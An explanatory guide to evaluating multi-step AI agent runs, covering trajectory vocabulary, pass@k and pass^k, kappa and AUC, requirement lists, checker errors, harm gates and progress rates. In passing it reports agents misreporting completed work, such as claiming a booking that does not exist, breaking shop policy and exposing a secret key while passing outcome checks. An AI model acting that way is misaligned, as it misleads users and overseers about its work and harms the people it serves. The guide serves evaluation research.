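# How to evaluate multi-step AI agent runs beyond their final outcome

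## What an agent run records and what a pass or fail leaves out

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message, and reading the results before it acts again. Companies use agents to serve customers, repair software and prepare documents. Evaluators mostly judge agents by the final result of each task, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests or a refund appears in the shop's records. The share of tasks an agent passes then appears on a leaderboard or in a product announcement.

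A pass or fail records only whether an agent's attempt succeeded, not the steps it took. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents, which contained 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per attempt.

Some vocabulary helps in talking about the rest. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. A step is one action or message by the agent, together with the response it gets. The trajectory is the full record of the run, in order. For a run with m steps, Bjarnason and colleagues write it as

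C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Gₘ ⊕ Rₘ

where C₁ is the opening instructions, each G is what the model writes, each R is what the tools or the user send back, and ⊕ joins the texts end to end. The responses belong in the record because the agent reads them before it chooses its next step. Small differences early on can send two runs of the same task down different routes, and in these experiments runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

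Terminology varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for a run and "transcript" or "trace" for a trajectory. Authors also divide runs into steps differently. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) treats each step as a thought, an action and a result, while a sample trajectory in Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes reasoning with no tool call as a separate step. Step counts from two logs are therefore comparable only if both logs divide runs in the same way.

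A session is everything that passes between one user and the agent, and it may contain several requests from the user. Evaluators always test the model together with a scaffold, or harness, which is the program that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. The scaffold can affect performance a good deal. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of 500 software issues with one scaffold and 34.9% with another.

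An outcome check tests the final state or answer and returns pass or fail. For coding agents, it usually runs the project's tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents for an online shop or an airline, with a language model playing the customer. When the conversation ends, a script compares the database with the one correct final database and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The database is better evidence than the agent's own account because, as Anthropic points out, an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists.

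### One run, step by step

Take an invented run in a clothing shop. A customer asks for a refund on a jacket.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifies the customer's identity | The details match the account |
| 2 | Looks up the order | One jacket, delivered |
| 3 | Looks up the order again | The same record |
| 4 | Says the jacket can be returned | The customer: "exchange it for a large instead" |
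| 5 | Looks up the refund policy | The policy text |
| 6 | Acknowledges the exchange | No reply |
| 7 | Checks stock of the large | In stock |
| 8 | Files the exchange | The shop's system records it |
| 9 | Checks stock of the large again | In stock |
| 10 | Confirms the exchange to the customer | The customer leaves |

A raw log has the same content but is harder to read. Step 8 would be a single function call, such as a call to τ-bench's exchange tool, which takes an order number, the codes of the old and new items, and a payment method.

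The outcome check tests whether the shop's database shows an exchange of this jacket for a large and no refund. Both conditions are true, so the run passes.

Someone who reads the trajectory would question three steps. Step 3 repeats step 2 and finds nothing new. At step 5 the agent looks up the refund policy just after the customer has stopped wanting a refund, although it may have had a reason if the shop keeps its exchange rules on the same page. Step 9 checks stock for an exchange that the agent has already filed. None of these steps harmed the customer or affected the verdict.

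### What the verdict hides

Suppose the stock service had gone down at step 7 and the agent had given up. By then it had identified the customer, found the order and registered the change of plan. The database would contain no exchange, so the run would fail. An agent that greeted the customer and then closed the chat would leave the same database and also fail. Anthropic uses a similar case to argue for partial credit, calling a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but can't process the refund "meaningfully better" than one that fails immediately.

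Near misses of this sort seem to be common, at least in software. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) compared 679 failing runs with successful runs on the same tasks and found that 54.9% of the failures stayed fairly close to a successful route. They suggest that roughly half of failures are recoverable, but they infer this from resemblance, and a run can resemble a successful one right up to a mistake that no small correction would fix.

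Passing runs can mislead as well. An agent might skip the identity and stock checks and file the exchange straight away. If the customer happens to be the account holder and a large happens to be in stock, the final database will match the one in the table and the run will get the same verdict. With another customer, the same shortcut could fail. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in their own benchmark an agent can return an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy, and still pass. A run that passes the outcome check despite a poor process is a lucky pass, and Sahoo and colleagues classify 10.7% of passing coding runs this way.

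Few benchmarks test whether agents check their own work. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 64 benchmarks for agents that operate computers or robots and finds 3 that explicitly assess whether the agent verifies the outcome of its actions. In the others, careful checking affects the score only if it changes the result.

A check written in advance can give the wrong result when the customer changes the request. The check on the jacket run works because its writer knew the customer would end up wanting an exchange. A check based on the opening message would have looked for a refund, so it would have failed that run and passed one where the agent ignored the change and paid the refund. Most agent benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping the user's goal fixed, as Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) observe in *AgentChangeBench*. Even with a fixed goal, a check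 written in advance can reject a good result. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the user better off.

Outcome checks are still useful because they are fast, cheap to run and hard to dispute. Yao and colleagues preferred a database comparison to subjective ratings because two customers can phrase the same request differently and still end with the same database. Anthropic also warns evaluators against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee.

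So a score for the path needs a justification. It may be useful for debugging. OpenAI recommends grading trajectories because they help developers understand why an agent succeeds or fails. But many of the quantities that can be computed from a log may be noise, or may only restate the pass or fail. Evaluators need to know which scores provide accurate information about success that the outcome check does not.

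### Statistics for answering the question

The success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of runs. It is usually measured with one run per task, which makes it less reliable than it looks. Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the same 500 tasks ten times for each of twelve set-ups, and the gap between the best and worst repetition of a set-up ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not reduce this variation. A published gain of two or three points from single runs may therefore be due to chance.

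Two further measures apply when an agent tries the same task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k pass. Both equal the success rate when k = 1. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a flight-rebooking agent with a 70% success rate. Its pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, and its pass^3 is 0.7³, or about 34%.

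That arithmetic treats the 70% as exact, but in practice an evaluator has only a handful of runs. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, count combinations instead. Ten runs with 7 passes contain 120 different sets of three. All three runs pass in 35 of these sets, so the estimate of pass^3 is 29% rather than 34%. At least one run passes in 119 of them, so pass@3 is 99%. The evaluator calculates this for each task and then averages over tasks.

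In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize mean success rates because they cannot separate an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Suppose a test has two tasks, and an agent always passes one and never passes the other. Averaged over the two tasks, its success rate, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 50%. A second agent that passes each task half the time also has a 50% success rate, but its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%.

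Real agents fall between those extremes. In one set-up that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the coding model DeepSWE-preview had a success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The agent evidently solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

The right measure depends on the job. Anthropic suggests pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where customers expect the agent to work every time. The choice can change which model ranks first. In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each model three runs at each of 229 tasks and required a minimum process score as well as a good result. Claude Opus 4.7 led on pass@3, with 76.4% against 71.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 led on pass^3, with 51.1% against 46.7%.

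Neither measure gives credit for near misses, because both count only passes and fails. Rana and colleagues found that on some tasks where the customer changes the goal, pass^k was zero while a score with partial credit was 40–60%. To account for near misses, *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks, reports the mean share of criteria met alongside pass@1, pass@8 and pass^8. Its leaderboard still requires a run to meet every criterion, on the grounds that all of them are essential.

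Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relation. It runs from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise together in a perfect straight line). Suppose a judge, meaning a language model that reads a trajectory and grades it, gives four runs 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a human expert gives the same runs 2, 1, 4 and 3. The correlation is 0.6. If the judge instead gives 3, 4, 5 and 6 where the expert gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1, although the judge is two points too generous every time. A high correlation therefore shows only that two graders order runs similarly, and their actual scores may still differ. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.466 between process scores and task success. The square of 0.466 is about 0.22, so a straight-line relation accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation.

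Kappa measures agreement after a correction for chance. Two graders who pass nearly everything will often agree without reading a word. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders judge ten runs. Each passes eight, and they agree on eight of the ten verdicts. By chance, they would both pass a run 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, for a total of 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each grader had passed five runs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same eight matching verdicts would give a kappa of 0.6. An 80% agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Sahoo and colleagues asked five engineers and two language models to sort 200 agent actions into four types, such as exploring or testing. Raw agreement was 96.0%, and kappa (in a version for more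 than two graders) was 0.933.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score separates passing runs from failing ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen passing run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failing run. If three passing runs score 9, 7 and 4, and two failing runs score 6 and 3, there are six pairs to compare. The passing run has the higher score in every pair except 4 and 6, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score unrelated to success would have an AUC of 0.5.

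The process score in *AgentLens* has an AUC of 0.766 against the outcome check. Sahoo and colleagues rightly treat this figure as only a sanity check. A score that copied the outcome check would have an AUC of 1 but add no information, and correctly marking down lucky passes would lower the AUC. An evaluator therefore needs some evidence of success from outside the outcome check to judge whether a process score is useful.

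## Deciding whether the goal was completed

An evaluator has to define success before testing whether a process score predicts it. This means deciding which requirements to write down, which of them are essential, what evidence would show whether each one was met, and how to turn the results into a score.

### Writing down the requirements

A requirement is a condition that an evaluator can mark as met or unmet. The jacket exchange might have four.

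| Requirement | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The shop has an exchange for a large on record | Database |
| The shop has paid no refund for the jacket | Database |
| The agent verified the customer's identity | Tool log |
| The agent told the customer that the exchange went through | Messages |

The list leaves the repeated order lookup and the late stock check to a process score.

A bad list of criteria causes errors that later steps can't easily fix. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe revising a grader for web tasks over 32 experiments. They attribute roughly half of the grader's gain in agreement with human raters to better lists.

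Their lists came from a language model, which often added requirements that the user had never stated. If it had added "offers free return shipping" to the jacket list, a perfect run would have scored four out of five. Overlapping requirements also distort the score. If the list mentions the right size under the stock check, the exchange and the confirmation, an agent that picks a medium loses three points for one mistake. Rosset and colleagues have the model write the list before it sees the run, because otherwise it tailors the criteria to whatever the agent did. They also mark some requirements as conditional. For example, "Exchange it for a large, or refund me if you have none" contains two requirements, and the grader should drop one once it knows what was in stock.

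Deciding which requirements are essential is harder, since users rarely say what they would give up. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that someone who asks for a restaurant table through Resy would accept the same booking through OpenTable. They also assume that most people would forgive rounding $5.95 to $6, but that a buyer would object to a warranty they never requested. These are guesses, and a diner with loyalty points might not accept the switch to OpenTable. Evaluators who write their own tasks can avoid guessing by stating which constraints are firm.

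### Choosing the evidence

For anything the agent was supposed to change, the final state is usually the best evidence. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes a task in which the agent has to fill a shopping cart, and its check allows for several acceptable carts:

success = 1 if N(final state) = N(g) for at least one acceptable goal state g, otherwise 0

N reduces a state to the details that matter, such as the items and their quantities. It ignores display order and converts equivalent package sizes. An agent that puts the wrong item in the cart and corrects it before the end gets full credit.

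The final state often doesn't show what the agent told the user or whether it asked permission, so evaluators need to check those requirements against the messages and the tool log. Other requirements, such as the tone of an email, are hard to check with a script. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks, has a language model judge such cases using a yes-or-no checklist. The model's verdicts make up 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task.

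An evaluator should also record whether the run ended normally and left something to grade. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) calls this valid completion and measures it separately from success. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day workflows, Kimi K2.7 scored 12 out of 100 with a scaffold where every run ended validly, and 59 with another where only 53% did.

### All or nothing, or a share

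With n requirements, let mᵢ be 1 if the run met requirement i and 0 if it did not. The two usual formulas are

strict pass = 1 if every mᵢ = 1, otherwise 0

requirement share = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) uses the share of requirements met and collects a separate satisfaction rating, because a completed task can still leave the user dissatisfied. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports both this share and a strict pass for 61 coding tasks. The strict pass also requires the code to pass a baseline check, so an agent can meet every listed requirement and still fail.

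The two formulas can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents each handle four jacket exchanges.

| | Requirements met, by customer | Strict pass rate | Mean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4, 4, 1, 1 (of 4) | 50% | 62.5% |
| Agent B | 3, 3, 3, 3 (of 4) | 0% | 75% |

Agent A completes two exchanges and closes the chat on the other two customers. Agent B files every exchange but never confirms it to the customer. A shop that sends automatic confirmations might prefer B. If B had skipped the identity check instead, its scores would be the same, but the shop probably shouldn't use it. The share of requirements met doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every requirement equal weight.

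Agent A also earns a quarter of the credit for each customer it ignored, because it paid them no refund. Evaluators can find unearned credit like this by running an agent that does nothing through the test. Such an agent scores zero on *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports a slight reversal of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks with a partial score of 48.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% with a partial score of 49.5%. The partial scores are effectively tied, and the gap in completions is about six tasks. The results show more reliably that partial credit makes strong agents look alike. Their partial scores range from about 41% to 54%, while their completion rates range from 8% to 20%.

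Partial credit can be measured in several ways. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) groups checks into checkpoints and reports four measures. Suppose a task has one checkpoint with 2 checks, both correct, and another with 8 checks, of which 4 are correct. The task fails the strict measure. The share of fully correct checkpoints is 50%, the average fraction correct within a checkpoint is 75%, and the fraction of all checks correct is 60%. The paper describes the fraction of all checks as the loosest measure, but here it is lower than the average within checkpoints because the checkpoint with the lower score has more checks.

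Sometimes the choice of scoring formula hardly affects the ranking. *DMAIC-Bench* recomputed its ranking with 11 other ways of combining the same components. The top three agents stayed in the top three every time, and no agent moved more than two places.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) argues that pass or fail is too coarse for comparing strong agents. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the errors in the tests. The paper recommends graded credit, which separates agents that would otherwise tie but can't correct a faulty test. A sensible default is to lead with the strict pass rate, which is closest to what a user means by "done", and report the graded score beside it.

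### How checkers go wrong

A checker can reject a valid solution that its writer did not foresee, or record a failure on a task that no agent could have completed. It can also pass a run that broke a constraint it never tests. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a checker that looks only at the waypoints would pass a driving route.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often benchmarks wrongly record failures. They sampled 150 public trajectories scored as failures on five benchmarks, spread across agents and applications. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, each read every trajectory with its screenshots and labelled it as a genuine failure, a correct solution that the checker rejected, a broken task, or unclear.

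Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the trajectories without seeing the models' answers. These were the 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. For these 104, the audit used the groups' label where they agreed and a majority vote where they differed. For the other 46, it used the label both models had given.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct solution rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
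|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the recorded failures, the checker rejected a correct solution, and in 4.7% the task was broken. Another 3.3% were unclear. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker marked the run as a failure. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. AssistantBench relies on the open web, and some of its runs ran into CAPTCHAs or search engines that didn't work. WorkArena, which checks records and fields in business software, had no wrong verdicts in the sample.

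Errors of this size could matter on a leaderboard. If an agent is scored as failing 60% of its tasks, but 10.7% of those failures are actually successes, its success rate should be about six points higher than reported, before any correction for false passes.

The 15.3% is a rough figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%, and the samples for single benchmarks are too small to rank the benchmarks. The labels also depend on who assigns them and what evidence they see. On the 104 trajectories that people reviewed, which were harder than average, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Without screenshots, one model found 8 rejected solutions instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

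The audit covered only failures, so it gives no estimate of false passes. Rosset and colleagues found some evidence of these on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, where the standard grader passed 74.6% of runs by the agent Fara-7B and their own grader passed 37.9%. Their grader is strict, and on other samples it failed nearly a third of the runs that people judged successful, so the true success rate probably lies between the two figures.

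Dong and colleagues propose controls for each stage of a benchmark:

- **Tasks:** Replay a sample before release to confirm that the tasks are solvable. Version tasks, environments and checkers together, and retire stale ones.
- **Environment:** Fix and disclose the operating system image, application versions and scaffold. State what the agent may look up online, and make runs replayable.
- **Scoring:** Check exactly what the task states. Test each checker on valid alternatives and against human labels, and report how often it rejects correct work.
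- **Reporting:** Release full trajectories with screenshots. For each failure, say whether the fault lay with the task, the recorded evidence, the checker or the agent.

The last of these would help developers as well as auditors. The most common problem among the 122 genuine failures, at 29.5%, was that the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen continued to show no results.

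*OSWorld 2.0* follows several of these practices. Two people complete each task from start to finish, then several strong agents attempt it so the evaluators can look for loopholes and for valid solutions that the checker rejects.

### Requiring evidence of the work

For some goals, the procedure is part of the job. A bank that asks an agent to vet a business client wants it to carry out the checks, so a correct guess of "approve" is not enough.

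Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, define a success rate for such cases. They tested four models on SOP-Bench, a collection of industrial procedures with simulated tools and known answers. For each run they calculate

coverage = prescribed tools that the agent called / all prescribed tools

A run is grounded if its coverage is at least 0.5. The grounded success rate is the share of all runs that are both correct and grounded. If a procedure prescribes four tools, a run with a correct answer counts as a success only if the agent called at least two of them.

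DeepSeek V3.2, given the full procedure in its instructions, had a raw success rate of 82.6% and a grounded rate of 78.4%, averaged over 12 domains. Across the four models, 2.1–4.5% of runs were correct but ungrounded. These runs were concentrated in certain domains. In one that involves vetting businesses, 31–49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded.

The 0.5 threshold is a practical choice, meant to avoid failing correct runs when a procedure branches. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the grounded rate of the weakest model, Ministral 3 8B, from 61.3% to 58.3%, and that of the strongest, Kimi K2.5, from 86.0% to 85.4%. Schabert and Peters tried to require every necessary tool, but the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task needs. Coverage is a weak test at any threshold because it checks only tool names. An agent can pass after calling the tools in the wrong order, with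 the wrong inputs, or without using the results.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) checks more closely what the agent looked at. A person reviews a machine-readable contract that states which places the agent must search, which records it may see, and up to what date. A script then compares the log with the contract, without a judge. Suppose the question is whether an employee could have known on March 5 that a client was likely to leave. An agent that answers "yes" based on a March 12 report may be right about the client, but it has used evidence the employee did not have.

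The score combines the answer and the search:

score = (wₐ × answer score + wₜ × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²

The weights wₐ and wₜ depend on the type of question. For questions about whether something is missing, wₐ is 0.3 and wₜ is 0.7, because a "no" is weak evidence unless the agent searched the right places. The term v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke access or date rules.

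In Flynt's main example, an agent that had never opened a certain page wrongly reported that the page did not exist. Two language models that were given only the question and the agent's reply scored the reply 0.90 and 0.85. *GroundEval* gave it 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the trajectory, for a combined score of 0.191. The example shows how persuasive an unsupported reply can be. It gives only limited support to trajectory checks, because an ordinary answer check would also have caught the error, and the two judges had neither the log nor the correct answer.

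Such rules can penalize legitimate shortcuts, as when an agent already has the information a tool would return or finds a quicker route that the procedure's author missed. Some procedural rules are also trivial. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 customer service runs with a perfect outcome score broke at least one rule. A common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which few customers would mind.

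Schabert and Peters anticipate part of this objection. Their measure ignores the order of calls, allows extra tools, and adjusts the list of prescribed tools when a procedure branches. *GroundEval* likewise specifies what the agent must check and lets it choose how. Neither design shows whether a step was worth requiring. A useful test is to ask whether the organization would still want the step done if it already knew the answer was right. A bank would still want its client checks done, but a shop has no reason to insist on a second order lookup.

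Requiring the procedure also makes broken tasks more damaging. In a warehouse domain that Schabert and Peters excluded, a faulty barcode tool contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. An agent that followed the procedure step by step scored 45%. When the same model had more freedom, it scored 57% by copying a field from the task's input instead of relying on the tool. The shortcut scored higher because the test was broken, and a rule against shortcuts would not have fixed it. Publishing the raw and grounded rates together makes such cases easier to spot.

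### When harm should cancel success

An agent can meet every requirement and still do damage that nobody thought to forbid. Rosset and colleagues therefore search each trajectory separately for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the cart. If they find one, they almost always count the outcome as failed, but they lower the process score only in proportion to the side effect's seriousness.

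*SQBench* (2026) subtracts a risk penalty from completion, with a floor of zero. A run that completes everything but incurs a penalty of 0.2 scores 0.8, the same as a harmless run that completes 80% of the work. A user would want to know which happened. *SQBench* avoids this problem in its main ranking by using a strict pass, which requires full completion and no penalty.

A gate of this kind can greatly lower measured success rates. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 to check three models' successful runs on τ-bench for six types of violation, including breaking policy and misreporting data. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. When violations counted as failures, no model succeeded on all four attempts for more than 24% of tasks. GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested, so it graded its own runs. Any violation a judge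 flags by mistake also turns a good run into a failure.

A zero is easiest to justify when the harm is serious or irreversible and the evidence is clear. In *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent uploaded a code repository as requested but exposed a secret access key with it. Few users would call that task complete. In another run, an agent with 398 MB of disk space left downloaded 372 MB of audio files and filled the disk. That was careless and risked a crash, but the user could delete the files, so reporting the harm separately seems fairer than giving a zero. *OSWorld 2.0* reports both kinds of harm separately from its completion score, and checks for them on only some tasks.

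Separate reports can also grade how severe any damage was. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a five-point scale, from 1 for severe and unnecessary damage to 5 for little or none.

The multiplier in *GroundEval* is a compromise between a gate and a separate report. If a quarter of the tool calls break the rules, the score falls by 44%. But a rate is a poor measure of rare, serious harm, because one forbidden look at a confidential file in 100 calls would lower the score by only 2%. An evaluator who uses such a multiplier still needs a gate for any violation that is unacceptable even once.

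## Measuring progress toward the goal at each step

The share of requirements met describes a run at its end, but an evaluator can calculate a similar share after every step to see when the agent moved forward and where it got stuck. The usual measure is the progress rate, the share of a task's subgoals that the agent has reached by a given step. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *AgentBoard*, a benchmark of 1,013 household, game, web and tool-use environments.

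### Two formulas and a worked run

For some tasks, a script can compare the current state directly with the goal. Let sᵢ be the state after step i, g the goal, and f a matching score between 0 and 1. The progress rate after step t is

rₜ = the largest value of f(sᵢ, g) for i = 0, 1, …, t

In a spreadsheet task, f is the share of cells that match the finished sheet. In a block puzzle, it is the share of goal conditions that hold. If block A should be on block B and block B on the table, but both blocks are on the table, f is 0.5.

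Direct comparison works poorly when the states along the way don't resemble the goal. Suppose the goal is a clean egg in the microwave. Opening the fridge is a useful first step, but it makes the kitchen look no more like the goal. For such tasks, people split the goal into K subgoals, here opening the fridge, taking the egg, cleaning it and putting it in the microwave. The formula becomes

rₜ = the largest value of [f(sᵢ, g₁) + f(sᵢ, g₂) + … + f(sᵢ, g_K)] / K for i = 0, 1, …, t

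where each f is now 1 if the state matches the subgoal and 0 if it does not. A script typically decides this by searching the environment's reply for a phrase such as "You pick up the pencil". Because both formulas take the largest value so far, the progress rate never falls.

The jacket exchange could have four subgoals: identity verified, order found, large in stock, and exchange filed.

| Step | What the agent does | Subgoal reached | Progress rate |
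|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifies the customer's identity | Identity verified | 0.25 |
| 2 | Looks up the order | Order found | 0.5 |
| 3–6 | Repeats the lookup, talks to the customer, reads the refund policy | None | 0.5 |
| 7 | Checks stock of the large | Large in stock | 0.75 |
| 8 | Files the exchange | Exchange filed | 1.0 |
| 9–10 | Checks stock again, confirms the exchange | None | 1.0 |

The measure also separates the two failed runs described earlier. The agent that gave up when the stock service went down ends at 0.5, and the one that only greeted the customer ends at 0.

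The flat stretch from step 3 to step 6 is harder to interpret. Step 3 was wasted, but at step 4 the agent learned that the customer wanted an exchange, and no subgoal covers that. A reviewer can therefore use a plateau to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove that anything went wrong. The subgoals also have to fit the current request, since a list written for the original refund would track progress toward an outdated goal.

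The rate reaches 1.0 before the agent tells the customer about the exchange, although the earlier list of requirements included that message. An evaluator who uses both lists should make sure they match, or a run can score 1.0 and still fail.

Steps after completion need their own measure. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) define overrun as the number of actions after the first verified completion, excluding one for the final answer. The jacket run has an overrun of 1 because of the late stock check.

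### The evidence from AgentBoard

Progress rates are most useful when nearly every run fails. In *AgentBoard*, the small models Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b completed 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. The paper concludes that Mistral-7b is generally the better agent. "Generally" is a little strong, because about 60% of the gap in progress came from two of the nine task sets, one on science experiments and one on database queries. The gap is also smaller in the paper's confidence intervals, which are 19.1% ± 1.9 for Llama2-13b and 22.6% ± 0.2 for Mistral-7b.

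Much stronger agents show the same kind of gap between progress and success on hard tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours per task. On 30 tasks, the agent had to reproduce the behaviour of scientific or engineering software from examples. The average score was 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit awarded in six stages. The agents clearly did a lot of work that the pass-or-fail score missed, though the size of the gap depends on how much credit the benchmark's designers assigned to each stage.

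Progress and success can also rank agents differently. In *AgentBoard*, CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% against 10.0%). The larger model often failed to issue the "finish" action in tasks with tools. *AgentBoard* presents the progress rate's tolerance of such failures as an advantage. This tolerance helps when measuring underlying ability, but a user waiting for an answer would care that the agent never finished.

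To check the progress rate against human judgment, the researchers collected 60 trajectories for each of 8 tasks from GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-67b. Four raters read each trajectory without seeing the automatic score and rated its progress as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Their mean rating correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 on every task.

That is strong agreement, but all four raters were authors of the paper, and the authors had also labelled the subgoals. They probably shared an idea of what counted as progress before reading any runs. Outsiders or customers might divide the tasks into different subgoals. The raters also judged how far each run had got, which doesn't show whether a run at 75% is more likely to succeed on another attempt than a run at 25%.

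### Written notes and a judge

Hand-coded subgoals take a lot of work to write, and people make mistakes in them. When *AgentBoard*'s annotators inspected a sample of their own labels, they found and corrected errors in 25% of the text-adventure games and 10% of one set of household tasks.

Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, replace the matching code with grading notes, which are subgoals in plain language such as "Agent should enable Wifi". A judge reads the task, the trajectory and one note, and decides whether the agent achieved it. The judge repeats this several times for each note, and the majority verdict is used. Progress is the fraction of notes achieved.

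The method also has two scores for agents that attempt a task k times. If p₁, …, pₖ are the progress values at the end of the k runs, then for each task

thresholded pass@k = 1 if at least one p reaches the threshold, otherwise 0

MaxProgressRate@k = the largest of p₁, …, pₖ

The evaluator averages each score over all tasks. A threshold of 1 gives ordinary pass@k. A lower threshold, such as the 0.95 that Li and colleagues use, also counts near-complete runs as successes. MaxProgressRate@k has no threshold, so it keeps all of the best run's partial credit.

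Suppose two agents each attempt the jacket exchange three times.

| | Progress in each run | Pass@3, threshold 1 | Pass@3, threshold 0.75 | MaxProgressRate@3 | Mean progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Steady agent | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Chong and colleagues tested agents on a set of easy airline tasks, with 20 runs per task and a simulated user who gave clear instructions. GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large both had a best-of-20 score (MaxProgressRate@20) of 1.00, but their mean progress was 0.95 and 0.65 respectively. A best-of-20 score is a poor guide to the service a customer would get on one attempt, so the mean should appear beside it.

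Two further scores measure speed. The area under the progress curve is higher when the agent reaches subgoals early. (This is not the AUC that compares passing and failing runs.) Progress per turn divides the final progress by the number of turns the agent needed to reach it. Chong and colleagues count conversational turns, but the same calculation works with steps. If straight lines join the points in the jacket run, the area over ten steps is 6.0 out of a possible 10, or 0.60. If the agent had skipped the repeated order lookup at step 3 and the refund policy lookup at step 5, the area would be 0.70, with progress held at 1.0 after the run ends. Progress per step would rise from 1/8 to 1/6. Skipping the late stock check at step 9 as well would change neither score, because that step comes after the task is complete.

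Rewarding early progress can penalize an agent for asking questions first. In one task about finding a reminder, GPT-5 asked for clarification before using its tools, while Mistral Nemo asked afterwards. Both had a progress per turn of 0.20, but the area was 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Mistral Nemo. Searching first does no harm when the task is to find a reminder, but most users would want the agent to ask before deleting one.

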